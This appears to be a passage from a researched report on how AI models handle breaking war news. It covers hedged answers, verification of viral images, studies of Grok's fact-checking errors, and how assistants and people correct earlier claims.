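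In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) found that marking doubt in more detail did not make people more careful. They gave 192 people hard medical questions with AI answers, half of which were wrong. Highlighting the individual words the model was unsure of made people agree with it more often. Showing a score for each step of the reasoning made them less likely to search the web or open the links. No version reliably improved their accuracy. Perhaps people took the markings as a sign that someone had already checked the answers.

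Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight AI users. One thought a high confidence score meant the chatbot had double-checked its answer. Others took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right, the share of it that was right, or the share that matched its source. In an experiment with 5,151 people, confidence labels and source labels had only small effects on how people judged a chatbot, and these effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct.

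None of these experiments involved war news, and frightened or partisan readers may react differently. Still, the results support attaching each hedge to one claim and giving a reason the reader can check. A user learns more from "No reporter has reached the base" than from "confidence: 60%", including what to look for next.

### Where to put the caution

NPR's test included a false story that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment there. Meta AI attributed the claim to a 2025 report in the French magazine *Le Point* and summarised what had "been reported". NPR found that *Le Point* had published no such story. Pro-Russian sites and Russian state media had spread a video that imitated the magazine.

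Meta AI wrote that it had found no official confirmation of more than 20,000 illegal stays, but only in the sixth paragraph, under the heading "Context & caveats". By then the reader had seen a respected magazine's name attached to the story and had little reason to doubt it. Morgan Wack, the Zurich researcher, told NPR that a caveat is better than none, but he doubted that it excuses making people scroll past repeated disinformation to find it.

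Moving this caveat about official confirmation to the top would have helped but not fixed the answer. Magazine investigations often lack official confirmation, so a reader could accept the caveat and still believe the story. The main doubt was whether *Le Point* had published it, which Meta AI could have checked by searching the magazine's site. A better opening would have been, "I can't find any such report by *Le Point*, and the sites repeating the claim include Russian state media."

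A caution should come before the claim or in the same sentence, and it should address whatever is most likely to be wrong. A general warning at the bottom of the answer that AI can make mistakes meets neither requirement.

### Refusing to answer and sending users elsewhere

Chatbots used to avoid some of these problems by declining to answer. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares how ten chatbots responded to false claims in the news at two points a year apart. The last row below is the remainder after subtracting the other two rows.

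| Response | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No answer | 31% | 0% |
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Rejected the false claim | 51% | 65% |

NewsGuard calls this a "structural tradeoff" of giving chatbots live web search. As refusals fell by 31 percentage points, false answers rose by 17 and correct ones by 14. If the new answers replaced refusals, they were right about 45% of the time, which is just below the threshold even when both mistakes are equally bad. This inference is rough because both the claims and the chatbots changed over the year.

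The test probably makes refusal look better than it is, because it used only false claims and so could not show how often refusals kept true news from people. It also included prompts written to get around the chatbots' safeguards (Desmarais, *Which AI chatbot spews the most false information?*), and refusing those is often the right response. The results also vary a lot from month to month. NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) put false answers at only 20% in July 2025, and its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put them at just over 28% in January 2026.

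Answering every question does not have to produce so many errors. In August 2025, Claude repeated false claims 10% of the time and Gemini 17%, while Perplexity's rate had risen from zero to 46% in a year. The difference between chatbots was as large as the effect that NewsGuard attributes to chatbots no longer refusing to answer.

An assistant that refuses to discuss a war at all would leave the people who most need an answer without one. It would also be treating a well-documented strike from last month like a rumour from the last ten minutes. The best argument for refusing is that a fluent summary can make a rumour look like news.

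Sending the user to live coverage avoids some of that harm, because editors can update a live page every few minutes, while a chat reply doesn't change. Google does something similar when it shows press articles instead of an AI Overview for breaking news. However, the best page may be behind a paywall or in a language the user can't read, and its top headline may be one army's claim. Many users won't click the link. Someone in danger also needs the local emergency service's alerts more than a newspaper's live blog.

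In a hedged answer, an assistant can combine sources in several languages, separate each side's claims from what others have confirmed, and explain what information is missing. This works only if the assistant hedges the right claims and readers notice the hedges, and the experiments give reason to doubt both.

In the first hours after an attack, the best response is probably a short answer that attributes each claim and links to live coverage. Users then learn that the claim is in dispute even if they don't click the link, and they can click it for newer information than the assistant had. The assistant should refuse only when its search fails or when a user asks it to invent or spread a false story. If a user asks how many pilots died and nobody has published a count, the assistant should say so rather than refuse to answer.

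### The same question at one hour, twelve hours and three days

Suppose residents post about explosions near the air base at 9pm on Monday, and people ask an assistant whether missiles hit it. The table gives invented probabilities for three claims, based on the evidence available at each time. Asserting a false claim is four times as bad as withholding a true one, so with the hedges described earlier, the assistant should assert a claim if its probability is above 0.89 and hedge it if its probability is from 0.67 to 0.89.

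| Claim | One hour | Twelve hours | Three days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles or debris damaged the base | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| At least one missile hit it directly | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| The attack destroyed eight or more aircraft | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

At 10pm the only evidence is the residents' videos and the two governments' statements. The assistant could write:

"No independent source has confirmed whether missiles hit the base. Residents have posted videos of explosions near it since about 9pm. Country A's defence ministry says its missiles destroyed eight aircraft there, but early claims like this are often too high. Country B says it shot down every missile. I searched at 10pm in English and both countries' languages and found no journalists' reports from the scene and no satellite images. This live page has the latest reports. If you are near the base, it's safest to follow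 local emergency alerts now, without waiting for confirmation."

None of the three claims is probable enough to assert, so the answer opens by saying they are unconfirmed. It also says that the figure of eight aircraft is probably too high, because the chance of that is 0.80. The threshold for including safety advice is much lower, and the advice doesn't depend on the rest of the answer.

By 9am on Tuesday, a news agency photographer has taken pictures of a burnt hangar from outside the fence. Country B has changed its account and now says that debris from a missile it shot down fell inside the base. The answer becomes:

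"Yes, the attack damaged the base, but it is not yet clear whether a missile hit it directly. A news agency photographed a burnt hangar there this morning. Country B says falling debris caused the damage, and Country A says its missiles hit their targets. A direct hit is likely (55–80%). That estimate relies on photographs taken from a distance, and satellite images could change it. Country A's claim that it destroyed eight aircraft is unconfirmed and probably too high."

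Country B admitted the damage against its own interest, so the assistant can now assert that the damage occurred. B's explanation that debris caused it is self-serving, so the answer attributes that explanation to B. The answer gives the likelihood and the quality of the evidence in separate sentences. If the company has not tested the assistant's calibration, the answer should omit the numbers in brackets and keep the sentence about the photographs.

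By Thursday evening, a commercial satellite company has published clear images, and independent analysts have compared them with pictures from the previous week. The assistant could now answer:

"Yes, missiles hit the base on Monday night and destroyed at least two aircraft. Satellite images show two new craters in the runway, a burnt hangar and the wreckage of two jets. Country A's claim of eight destroyed aircraft is probably too high, although the images can't show inside the hangars still standing. Country B still says that only debris fell on the base, which does not fit the craters."

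This answer is shorter than the others because less of it needs hedging. The two countries still disagree, but evidence from the craters has settled the question, so Monday's wording would now be misleading.

If the images had instead shown an undamaged runway and every aircraft in place, the assistant should say just as plainly that the missiles missed, provided the images covered the whole base and an independent analyst had confirmed their date. If cloud had hidden the runway, the answer should still open by saying that nobody has been able to check whether the missiles hit.

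## Checking viral posts, photographs and video

In the air base example, satellite images settled the question on the third day. On the first night, people are more likely to show an assistant a photograph or video from social media and ask, "Is this real?" That question can mean several things. A video may show a real fire that was filmed in another country or two years earlier, so answering "yes, it's real" can mislead even though the footage is genuine.

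### What an image can show by itself

An AI model that accepts images can list what is visible in a clear picture, such as a runway, a burnt hangar or a shop sign. It usually needs evidence from outside the picture to establish where and when it was taken and what caused the damage.

| Question | What the image may show | What usually has to come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| What is visible? | Objects, people, uniforms, readable text | Nothing, if the picture is clear |
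| Did an AI tool make it? | A watermark, a generator's logo, garbled lettering | Photographs of the real object, other footage of the same event |
| Where is it? | Signs, skylines, the shapes of buildings | Maps, satellite images, street photographs |
| When did it happen? | Season and time of day, rarely a date | The earliest copy online, satellite images from before and after |
| What caused the damage? | Sometimes a missile in flight or fragments on the ground | Weapons experts, reporters at the site |

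Models can fail even at reading the text in an image, which seems like the easiest of these tasks. *Grok Amplifies Misinformation*, a review by the Persian-language fact-checking service Factnameh, describes an AI-generated picture from the 2026 Iran war that showed a missile bearing the words "In memory of Epstein Island victims". When users asked Grok what was written on the missile, it answered "Death to Israel". Perhaps the model gave a likely slogan for an Iranian missile instead of reading the words in the picture.

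A watermark can give firmer evidence. Google's AI image tools embed an invisible watermark called SynthID, and anyone can upload a picture to Gemini and ask whether it contains one, according to PolitiFact. After the strike on the school in Minab, Iran's embassy in Austria published a picture of a blood-spattered schoolbag. Fact-checkers at the Spanish broadcaster RTVE used Google's detector and found that Google's AI had made the picture, according to EBU's *AI on the frontlines*. The strike was real, so an assistant that concluded from the fake picture that the attack was fake would have wrongly rejected a true report.

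Finding no watermark proves much less, because many AI tools don't add SynthID. Suppose half the pictures users doubt are AI-made, and the detector can find a SynthID mark in a quarter of the AI-made ones. If it finds nothing, the chance that the picture is AI-made falls only from 50% to 43%. A positive result needs care too, since Google also marks real photographs that people have edited with its AI tools.

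Sometimes only part of a video is genuine. The official account of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, posted a 72-second clip in which he seemed to address Iranians in Farsi. RTVE's fact-checkers found that the pictures were real and the voice was AI-generated. To give a useful answer about that clip, an assistant has to deal with the sound and the pictures separately.

### How human verifiers check an image

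Verifiers often start with a reverse image search, which looks for earlier copies of a picture or of a single frame from a video. During the 2026 war, an X user posted a photograph of armed men and claimed that they had just captured towns in northern Israel. PolitiFact's search led to a Reuters photograph of a Hezbollah exercise in May 2023. A copy that predates the claimed event shows that the picture is not of that event, but finding no older copy is weaker evidence that the picture is new, because the search may have missed one.

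Full Fact's *Clip of 2023 fire falsely shared as Indian missile attack* is about a video shared in 2025 as footage of an Indian strike near Pakistan's Nur Khan air base. The British fact-checkers found copies from 6 December 2023, with captions saying that tankers had collided in front of the base. If those captions were right, the 2025 posts had the right place but the wrong date and cause, so a verifier who checked only the location would have wrongly accepted the posts.

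Verifiers use geolocation to find out where a picture was taken, matching its visible features to maps and satellite images. In Minab, satellite images showed the school close to two Revolutionary Guard buildings that journalists could identify from signs in Farsi, and eyewitness videos helped confirm the site. The reporter Nilo Tabrizy published the coordinates on the day of the strike, so anyone could repeat the comparison. Geolocation doesn't supply a date, but satellite images from before and after an event can narrow down when it happened. Irish journalists used images from 2 March to identify fresh damage at Iran's Natanz nuclear site and Zahedan air base.

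Verifiers also compare a suspicious picture with known photographs of the same object. A video seemed to show Iran sinking the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln, but PolitiFact found that the lines on the deck in the video didn't match those in Associated Press photographs of the ship. The lack of other footage was another reason for doubt, because a sinking carrier would have had many witnesses.

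False accusations of fakery are common too. One X account claimed that a New York Times picture of a huge crowd in Tehran was AI-generated, but a photojournalist had taken it. Visual oddities are also becoming less useful for identifying fakes. Tal Hagin, an analyst in Israel who tracks war misinformation, told PolitiFact that even experienced people now find fabrications harder to spot.

### Grok's 312 answers about one airport video

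The most detailed study of an assistant checking war footage is *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war*, published by the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) in June 2025. The researchers collected Grok's posts in English, Arabic and Spanish from 12 to 15 June, and used an AI model to help pick out the roughly 130,000 that concerned the war. Nearly half of those dealt with verification or misinformation.

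An AI-generated video that supposedly showed Tel Aviv's Ben Gurion airport wrecked drew more than 6.8 million views. The man who posted it dared people to check it with Grok. He also asked Grok himself and got the reply that it was "likely fabricated". Users kept asking, 353 times in all, and got 312 replies.

Before a Community Note appeared under the post, 31% of Grok's answers confirmed that the video showed damage at the Tel Aviv airport. The figure is 34% if we include answers that confirmed the damage but placed it at another airport. Grok sometimes gave opposite answers within the same minute. It also reported the words "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport" in the video, where the only text was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic.

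Some answers attributed the damage to a missile that Yemen's Houthis had fired at Ben Gurion on 4 May. That attack was real, but it was not evidence about the video. Grok similarly judged an AI-generated clip of collapsing buildings authentic because CBS News, Newsweek and CNN had reported Iranian strikes on Israel. Those reports would have existed whether or not the clip was genuine, and real strikes give people a reason to make fakes. An assistant therefore needs evidence about the footage itself.

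The earliest screenshot of the Community Note is from 2:39pm. Grok began citing the note a minute later and used it to reject the video in 67 answers, though it still called the footage real in a few later ones. The video had not changed, so the improvement came from the people who had checked it.

Grok did better with a text-only rumour that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent and was safe in Israel. In more than 170 answers, it consistently said it could not verify this. Given a picture to interpret, it didn't reliably say when it couldn't verify a claim.

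### Old footage accepted and new photographs rejected

Grok had already misidentified footage a month earlier, during the fighting between India and Pakistan. It identified an old video of Khartoum airport in Sudan as a missile strike on Pakistan's Nur Khan air base, and said that a burning building in Nepal was "likely" Pakistan's response to Indian strikes (eNCA's *Hey chatbot, is this true?*). Pakistan's military said that India had fired missiles at Nur Khan, so a user who relied on the video could have been right that the base was attacked but misjudged the damage.

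Another clip, widely shared as an attack on Karachi's port, showed the aftermath of a plane crash in Philadelphia. The Indian fact-checking site Alt News quotes Grok's answer that the video "likely" showed Indian missile strikes, with a caution about a possibly unrelated "DUNKIN" sign. The sign, from an American doughnut chain, was the best clue to the location, but the answer included it only as a caveat to the wrong conclusion.

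BOOM, another Indian fact-checking outlet, found that Grok had misidentified a video-game dogfight as real combat and wildfires in Chile as an attack on the Pakistani city of Sialkot. Grok also reported "no evidence" of AI in a deepfake, an AI-manipulated video, in which Pakistan's military spokesman appeared to admit the loss of two jets. A system that accepted the clip as real would have treated it as an admission against the military's own interest.

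In the 2026 Iran war, Grok made the opposite error with genuine pictures from Minab. Factnameh reports that it mislocated a photograph of the victims' freshly dug graves to Jakarta, Indonesia. Google's Gemini also placed a photograph of the graves in the wrong country.

In *Iran, Pakistan, Kabul?*, Chandra (2026) followed a single video of the bombed school. Within about a day, Grok had told different users that it showed a 2014 attack on a school in Peshawar, a 2021 attack on a school in Kabul, and, correctly, the new strike in Minab. When a user asked for proof of the Peshawar claim, Grok linked to an NBC report whose footage looked nothing like the video. After the user objected, Grok replied that even a silver car matched and added, "No US-Israel strike on an Iranian school."

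Grok told another user that news of the attack came only from Iranian state media and could not be independently verified. That was a reason for uncertainty, but Grok used it to support calling the video a recycled hoax. The error also led users to accuse RTVE of publishing a fake photograph of the destruction. EBU quotes the broadcaster's complaint that Grok repeated its mistake "for hours" and called the media reports a hoax.

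Accepting the Khartoum video and rejecting the Minab pictures were opposite errors, but both could have come from relying on resemblance. Burning airports look much alike, as do ruined schools and rows of graves. A company that responded to the 2025 errors by telling its assistant to suspect recycled footage would have made the 2026 errors more likely. Requiring a match in specific details, such as the same cracks in the same wall, would reduce both kinds of error.

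Community Notes helped with the fake airport video, but they can't do as much for a genuine photograph. *Fact-check?* explains that X never displays a note whose writer has classified the post as "not misleading", so none of the 2,981 such notes on the posts in that study were shown. A note can still appear under a post that wrongly calls the photograph fake, but not under the photograph itself to confirm that it is real. Grok judged 51% of the posts to be true, among those it rated true or false, so the missing confirmations could matter about as often as the corrections.

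Professional fact-checks can fill some of the gap. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) counts 560 mentions of Factnameh, which ASL19 runs, in Grok's replies by 8 April. The mentions were in 17 languages, and many concerned the school in Minab. Daily mentions rose from 3 on 27 February to 147 on the first day of the war and 214 on the next. These figures count citations, not correct answers, and Grok was still giving wrong answers about Minab on those days. ASL19 also cites a survey in which 14.6% of fact-checking organisations blocked AI companies' web crawlers and another 22.6% didn't know whether they did. An assistant may be unable to find fact-checks from organisations that block its crawler.

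### Why answers change with the wording and language

Factnameh describes an AI-generated video of missiles falling like rain, in a uniform pattern and with no sound on impact. Grok misidentified it in both English and Arabic. It labeled the video real footage of Iranian strikes on Israel and gave it a date when users asked in English, but ruled out any link to Iran and linked it to Gaza when they asked in Arabic.

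Alex Mahadevan, who directs a media literacy project at the Poynter Institute, told Factnameh that Grok guesses what an image shows, partly from the words of the question, rather than examining it as a human investigator would. A user who asks whether a video shows Iran bombing Tel Aviv has given the model a place, a cause and an attacker, and the model can write a fluent answer using all three. Factnameh calls this "mirroring". In research with a group called Gazzetta, it found that some language models, but not all, adopt a question's vocabulary and assumptions.

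Search may add to the effect, because the model may interpret the video to match whatever pages a question in that language brings up. A language model can also, by chance, give different answers to an identically worded question. DFRLab found contradictory answers to similar questions about the airport, so careful wording would not have made Grok consistent.

Mahadevan recommends narrow requests, such as asking the model to read any visible text, list the landmarks or point out what is too blurred to identify. He advises against asking "Is this real?" because it pushes the model to guess at things the picture doesn't show. This is good advice for journalists, but most people on X will keep asking "is this true?" under posts.

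The assistant could itself describe the picture before reading the user's question or the post's caption, then search for the details it listed, and only then compare the results with the claim. In the Philadelphia case, it would have searched for a Dunkin' shop near a fire before it considered Pakistan. This order would not prevent misreadings like the one on the missile, and companies would need to test whether it reduces errors overall.

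### How often Grok agrees with fact-checkers

Fact-checkers write about striking failures, which don't show how often an assistant is wrong. Several teams have therefore studied large samples of what people ask Grok on X.

| Study | Period | Sample | Share asking for a fact-check | Audience of a typical reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok* | March–May 2025 | 169,137 exchanges | 17.8% | 44 views |
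| Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, in *Grok in the Wild* | August–November 2025 | 41,735 exchanges | 21.7% | 20 views after two days |
| Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?* | February–September 2025 | 1,671,841 requests to Grok and Perplexity | All | Not given |

Mei and colleagues found that Grok answered only 62% of requests. Most of its answers reach few people besides the person who asked, but a popular post can attract hundreds of separate answers, as the airport video did, and users sometimes repeat a wrong one. After Grok said that a photograph of a hungry girl in Gaza showed a Yazidi girl fleeing the Islamic State group in 2014, many users repeated the claim, according to a BBC journalist quoted by Alt News.

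War was a topic in 9.5% of the exchanges that Bobek and colleagues studied. Requests for Grok to verify a post usually came about six hours after it went up. For 85.7% of the posts that eventually got a helpful Community Note, a user had asked Grok before the note appeared. Grok therefore often has to answer before there is a human correction it could use.

Grok's popularity may also be reducing the number of those corrections. Indicator, a publication about online deception, describes research that found Community Notes had fewer contributors, notes and ratings in the three months after Grok's launch on X than earlier trends predicted. Renault and colleagues also found that fewer notes were proposed, but say their data cannot establish that Grok caused the decline.

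Only Renault's team compared the bots' answers with those of professional fact-checkers. The latest figures, which *Fact-check?* reports, come from a revised version of the paper that counts 1,555,275 requests. For that version, three hired fact-checkers rated 188 posts. Grok agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. In an earlier version, based on 100 posts, those figures were 54.5% and 64.0%. The gap shrank from about ten points to about one when the sample grew, and neither sample is large.

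It would be wrong to read 57.9% as Grok's accuracy, because the fact-checkers disagreed so often that even a perfect bot could not have matched them all. Suppose there are only two verdicts, each fact-checker is right with probability a, and their errors are independent. Two fact-checkers then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

An agreement rate of 59.3% implies that a is about 0.72. A perfect bot would then agree with a fact-checker only 72% of the time, and a bot that agreed 57.9% of the time would be right about 68% of the time. This is only a rough guide because the real ratings included verdicts between true and false, and some of the disagreements were probably between "true" and "partly true". In the earlier version of the paper, Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating to 52.6% of the posts they both judged, but gave opposite ratings of "true"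 and "false" to only 13.6%.

However, the comparison probably makes Grok look better at checking war footage than it is. The requests came mostly from discussions of politics, economics and current events, and all were in English. In the *Fact-check?* sample from early 2026, only about 5% of the questions Grok answered were about whether an image or video was authentic, so a bot could misjudge every video and its average score would barely change. An average also hides inconsistency. If Grok tells 31 people that a fake video is real and 69 that it is fake, a study that scores one answer per post will probably record a correct answer.

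Renault and colleagues also ran a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans and found that AI fact-checks changed people's beliefs about as much as professional ones do in other studies. This helps when the bot is right, but people may also believe its mistakes. Indicator strongly advises against trusting Grok on a single piece of conflict imagery, even though its verdicts may be right more often than wrong across many posts.

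### What to say about an image the assistant cannot place

Grok rarely admits that it doesn't know. In the *Fact-check?* data, it declined to give a verdict on 2.1% of the posts for which the researchers recovered an answer. Only 30% of its answers named a source or gave a link, while 60% referred vaguely to reports or searches. For a photograph from a war, a link to the matching picture is the most useful thing an assistant can give, because the user can then compare the two. A user spotted that the NBC footage didn't match the video from Minab.

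A model may fail to detect when it can't place an image, since Grok named Peshawar, Kabul and Minab with equal confidence. A company could test for this by having the model answer the same question several times before it replies to the user. If each answer about the airport video independently had a 31% chance of confirming it, five attempts would include at least one disagreement 84% of the time. When the answers disagree, the assistant could decline to name a place. Agreement should not count as verification, because the model could make the same mistake every time.

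If someone posts a video of a fire an hour after the explosions near the air base, and the assistant can't find a match, it could write:

"I can't tell where or when this was filmed. It shows a large fire behind a fence at night, and I can't read any signs. I found no older copy, but one may exist. Residents have reported explosions near the base tonight, but that doesn't prove this video was filmed there. A match between the fence or buildings and satellite images would help confirm the location."

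The answer treats the video and the attack as separate questions, so a user who later learns that the video is old has no reason to conclude that the base is unharmed. If the assistant had found an older copy, it should have said so first, linked to it and given the date: "This video is from at least December 2023, so it doesn't show tonight's attack. I don't yet know whether missiles hit the base."

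A reply bot has less room, and people may share its answer without the rest of the thread. It could write, "I can't confirm the place or date of this video. I found no older copy and no match with the base." Both sentences are about the video, so neither side can easily quote them as proof that the strike did or didn't happen.

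## Correcting an answer after the facts change

An assistant that can't tell where a video was filmed at 10pm may be able to by morning, but by then the person who asked has probably closed the app. Unlike a news article, a chat answer has no public page to correct, and nobody outside the conversation can spot a mistake and report it. If the user posts a screenshot, the company's later fixes won't change it. Many users also have no reason to return to a question they think is settled.

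A company therefore has three tasks: giving the next user a correct answer, correcting an earlier answer in the same conversation, and sending corrections to people who have left the conversation. An assistant can do the first without correcting what it told earlier users.

### Answering the next user correctly

Fact-checkers at Full Fact have tested the first task. They put neutrally worded questions about false claims to five models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4), asking each question just before publishing the fact check and again afterwards. Their August 2026 results list 39 major errors over five months, 33 from before publication and six from after. Some entries cover several models that got the same claim wrong. Full Fact doesn't give the total number of claims it tested, so readers can't calculate an error rate.

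The models often improved once a fact check was online. Three had accepted a fake picture of a damaged Ryanair cabin window, and all three corrected themselves. Three had also accepted a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant, and Full Fact lists only Grok as still accepting it afterwards. Some of the corrected answers cited Full Fact's articles, which suggests that the articles helped. The test had no comparison group of claims that Full Fact left unchecked, so other news reports may have helped too.

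Five of the six later errors were old ones that persisted. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest Gemini model in the test, made two of them. In one, it kept labeling real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated. The posts sharing the footage had given it a false caption, so doubting them was justified, but the model's answer would have led a user to dismiss a real fire.

The sixth error was new. Grok had correctly denied that Britain's prime minister had banned Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, from the UK, but it had falsely attributed a remark to Mamdani. After the fact check appeared, Grok dropped the remark but claimed that Mamdani was not the mayor. A company that checked only whether the original error was gone would have missed the new one.

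OpenAI and Google both objected that Full Fact had used developer interfaces instead of the consumer apps. OpenAI added that the questions linked to social media posts and did not include the image or video files, which may have left the models to infer what the files showed. Google said that when it retested the claims on the Gemini website, Gemini "consistently debunked" them. But Google ran that test after Full Fact had contacted it, when the fact checks were already online, so the test doesn't show how Gemini would have answered on the first day.

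Wrong answers can also affect later ones if people post them online. *When Generated Information Returns* (2026) describes how a disputed claim can survive as AI models draw on text that earlier models produced.

### Missing confirmations of true reports

Full Fact's articles could correct the models because someone had investigated a false claim and published the result. When an assistant has wrongly rejected a true report, often no such article exists.

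X doesn't display Community Notes that confirm a post, even when raters score them highly. *Fact-check?*, the October 2026 study of verification requests, found that 60.6% of the ratings on confirming notes were "Helpful", compared with 50.0% for notes calling a post misleading. X stopped giving confirming notes any status in March 2022 because raters often thought the posts didn't need a note. It later resumed rating them and, according to its documentation, plans to let them qualify for display.

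Professional fact-checkers rarely publish confirmations either. The same study found that only 8% of about 116,000 verdicts from 39 organisations rated the claim true. The share fell from 13% in 2015–2018 to 5% in 2022–2024. Wisconsin Watch, which answers readers' questions with a yes or a no, was an exception at 74%. This suggests that confirmations are rare largely because of how organisations choose what to check.

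People do ask about true reports. Of the posts on war and geopolitics that Grok rated true or false, it rated 50.8% true. That figure depends on Grok's judgement, which was badly wrong about Minab. A Perplexity model agreed with 84% of a sample of Grok's "true" verdicts across all topics. The real share is therefore probably substantial, though the two models could make the same mistakes.

Suppose an assistant calls a genuine video of a bombed school a hoax. Reporters may confirm the strike the next day without mentioning the video, while posts calling the video fake remain online. A second search for the video could find more support for the error than for the truth. Users may not catch the mistake themselves. *Fact-check?* cites a review of 67 articles in which people were worse at recognising true news than false news.

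An assistant that has wrongly called a genuine video fake shouldn't wait for a fact check before correcting itself. It can compare the video with a news agency's photographs of the same building. Fact-checkers could help by publishing more articles that confirm genuine footage, particularly when many people are calling it fake.

### Why people go on using corrected information

A user who reads a correction may still rely on the original information, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. *The continued influence effect and situation models* describes a typical experiment. Participants read that a waterworks shut down because a company had dumped toxic chemicals, then read that no evidence incriminated the company. Many still think the company should take responsibility.

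*Memory for Fact, Fiction, and Misinformation* (Lewandowsky, Stritzke and colleagues, 2005) found the same effect with real news from the 2003 Iraq War. The study surveyed 872 people at universities in the United States, Australia and Germany. The survey covered true events, invented ones, and reports that officials had retracted, such as the claim that Iraqi forces had executed prisoners of war. Among respondents who remembered a retracted report and knew about the retraction, the 62 Americans still rated the reports as true on average, while the 50 Germans rated them as false. About a third of the Americans also wrongly remembered that weapons of mass destruction had been found in Iraq, compared with 17% of Australians and 5% of Germans.

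The researchers attribute the difference mainly to suspicion. People who doubted the official reasons for the war were more likely to stop believing a report once they knew it had been retracted. The groups were small and differed in other ways, so this isn't proof, but it suggests telling users about the original source's incentive to mislead them when there is evidence of one.

The effect is usually smaller than the American result implies. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that corrections removed most, but not all, of the influence of false information. Corrections worked better when they were coherent, fitted the audience's worldview and came from the source of the error. They worked less well when people had heard the false claim several times or from a source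 they trusted, as people often have in a war.

One of the best-supported ways to correct a false account is to replace it with the true one. Lewandowsky and colleagues describe an experiment about a jewellery theft in which people went on inferring a suspect's guilt after reading his alibi, but stopped when the story ended with someone else's arrest. *Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation* says such complete success is unusual. One reason it gives for misinformation persisting after a correction is that people would rather keep an explanation they know is wrong than have a gap in the story.

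*The Role of Familiarity in Correcting Inaccurate Information* found that more detailed explanations changed beliefs for longer. Affirming the fact also sustained the change better than retracting the myth over one week, but not over three. A user who reads a correction once may therefore need to see it again.

After the al-Ahli hospital explosion, a correction that said only "Israel may not have done it" would have left readers without another explanation. A later correction could have added that American intelligence agencies thought a Palestinian rocket had probably misfired, but no such assessment existed when the first headlines appeared. An assistant must not invent an explanation, so an early correction may have to leave the cause open.

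Conversations with AI can still change some beliefs at that stage. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) recruited Americans with conspiratorial views about the 2024 attempt to kill Donald Trump or the 2025 killing of Charlie Kirk, an American political activist. Within 11 days of each event, some participants talked with a model instructed to reduce their belief. On a 100-point scale, their belief in their own theory fell about seven points more than that of people who discussed something unrelated with a model, and about six points more than that of people who read a list of known facts. In the conversations about the Trump attempt, when few facts were available, the model spent more time on what was still unknown and on asking what evidence would count.

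Seven points is a modest change, and most participants probably kept some of their suspicion. The instruction to reduce belief in a cover-up is also risky in a war. A model following it could have talked people out of the true suspicion that an American missile hit the school in Minab. An assistant should follow the evidence rather than try to lower a particular belief.

### Correcting an earlier answer in the same conversation

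Users may trust an assistant more when it corrects its own mistakes than when another source does, though companies may fear that admitting mistakes will lose users' trust. Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, had 120 people chat with a friendly bot that made a false health claim, for example that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. The bot itself, a second bot presented as an expert, or a web page then corrected the claim. All three reduced belief in it about equally. People rated the first bot's trustworthiness at 5.6 out of 7 when it corrected itself and 4.8 when either of the others did.

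This fits Walter and Tukachinsky's finding that corrections work better when they come from the source of the error. But Sen and Lee's participants saw the correction within about 15 minutes, and a user who has already shared a false report of a strike may be less forgiving. Admitting its error also didn't make the bot more accurate, so the extra trust may not be deserved.

The assistant can't correct an earlier answer unless it recognises that the answer may be out of date. Suppose a user returns on Tuesday morning and asks how long the runway repairs will take. Monday night's answer is still in the conversation, and the assistant may reuse it without searching.

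*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) compared models' decisions about whether to look something up again with what people thought the models should do. Without time stamps on the messages, the models scored about 50%, roughly the same as guessing. With time stamps, none scored above 65%. Instructions to consider the time helped most models only a little, while specific training looked more promising.

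A newer experiment, *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026), suggests that models can register that a date has passed and still answer as if it hadn't. The experiment gave five models a saved conversation about an appointment, then had the user return after the appointment date and ask how to plan the evening. Of 92 answers in which the model had checked the clock, 42 still treated the appointment as upcoming. Across several versions of the test, the models gave 120 such answers, and in 116 of them the model had written in its reasoning that the date was past. The error disappeared when the software gave the models an explicit statement that the date had passed.

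DeepSeek-V4-Flash made the mistake in 20 of 24 answers after checking the clock, while the later DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash made it in none of 21. All the conversations were invented, in Chinese and about appointments, so the rates may not apply to war news. The remedy is easy enough to try anyway. When someone reopens a conversation, the app could give the model a note that its last answer about the base is 11 hours old and that it must search again.

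The search matters as much as the reminder. Even with the explicit statement, 54% of the answers in Su and colleagues' test used wording associated with a completed appointment, although nothing showed whether the user had attended. An assistant could similarly assume that someone has confirmed last night's strike just because time has passed.

If the new search contradicts the old answer, the assistant should say so at the start, even if the user has asked about something else. For example, if it had wrongly stated country A's claim as fact, it could write:

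"At 10pm on Monday I told you that missiles had destroyed eight aircraft. I shouldn't have stated that as fact. The number came only from country A's defence ministry, which gains from a high count. Satellite images now show two destroyed jets and two new craters in the runway."

A correction identifies the old claim, explains where it came from and replaces it with a better-supported account. If a death toll has risen since the assistant gave an accurate answer, the assistant should call the new figure an update, because calling it a correction would suggest that the first figure was wrong at the time.

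### Time stamps, notices and alerts

Rechecking helps only people who come back. Companies could combine it with three other designs, all of which have weaker evidence behind them.

| Design | Whom it could help | Closest test |
|---|---|---|
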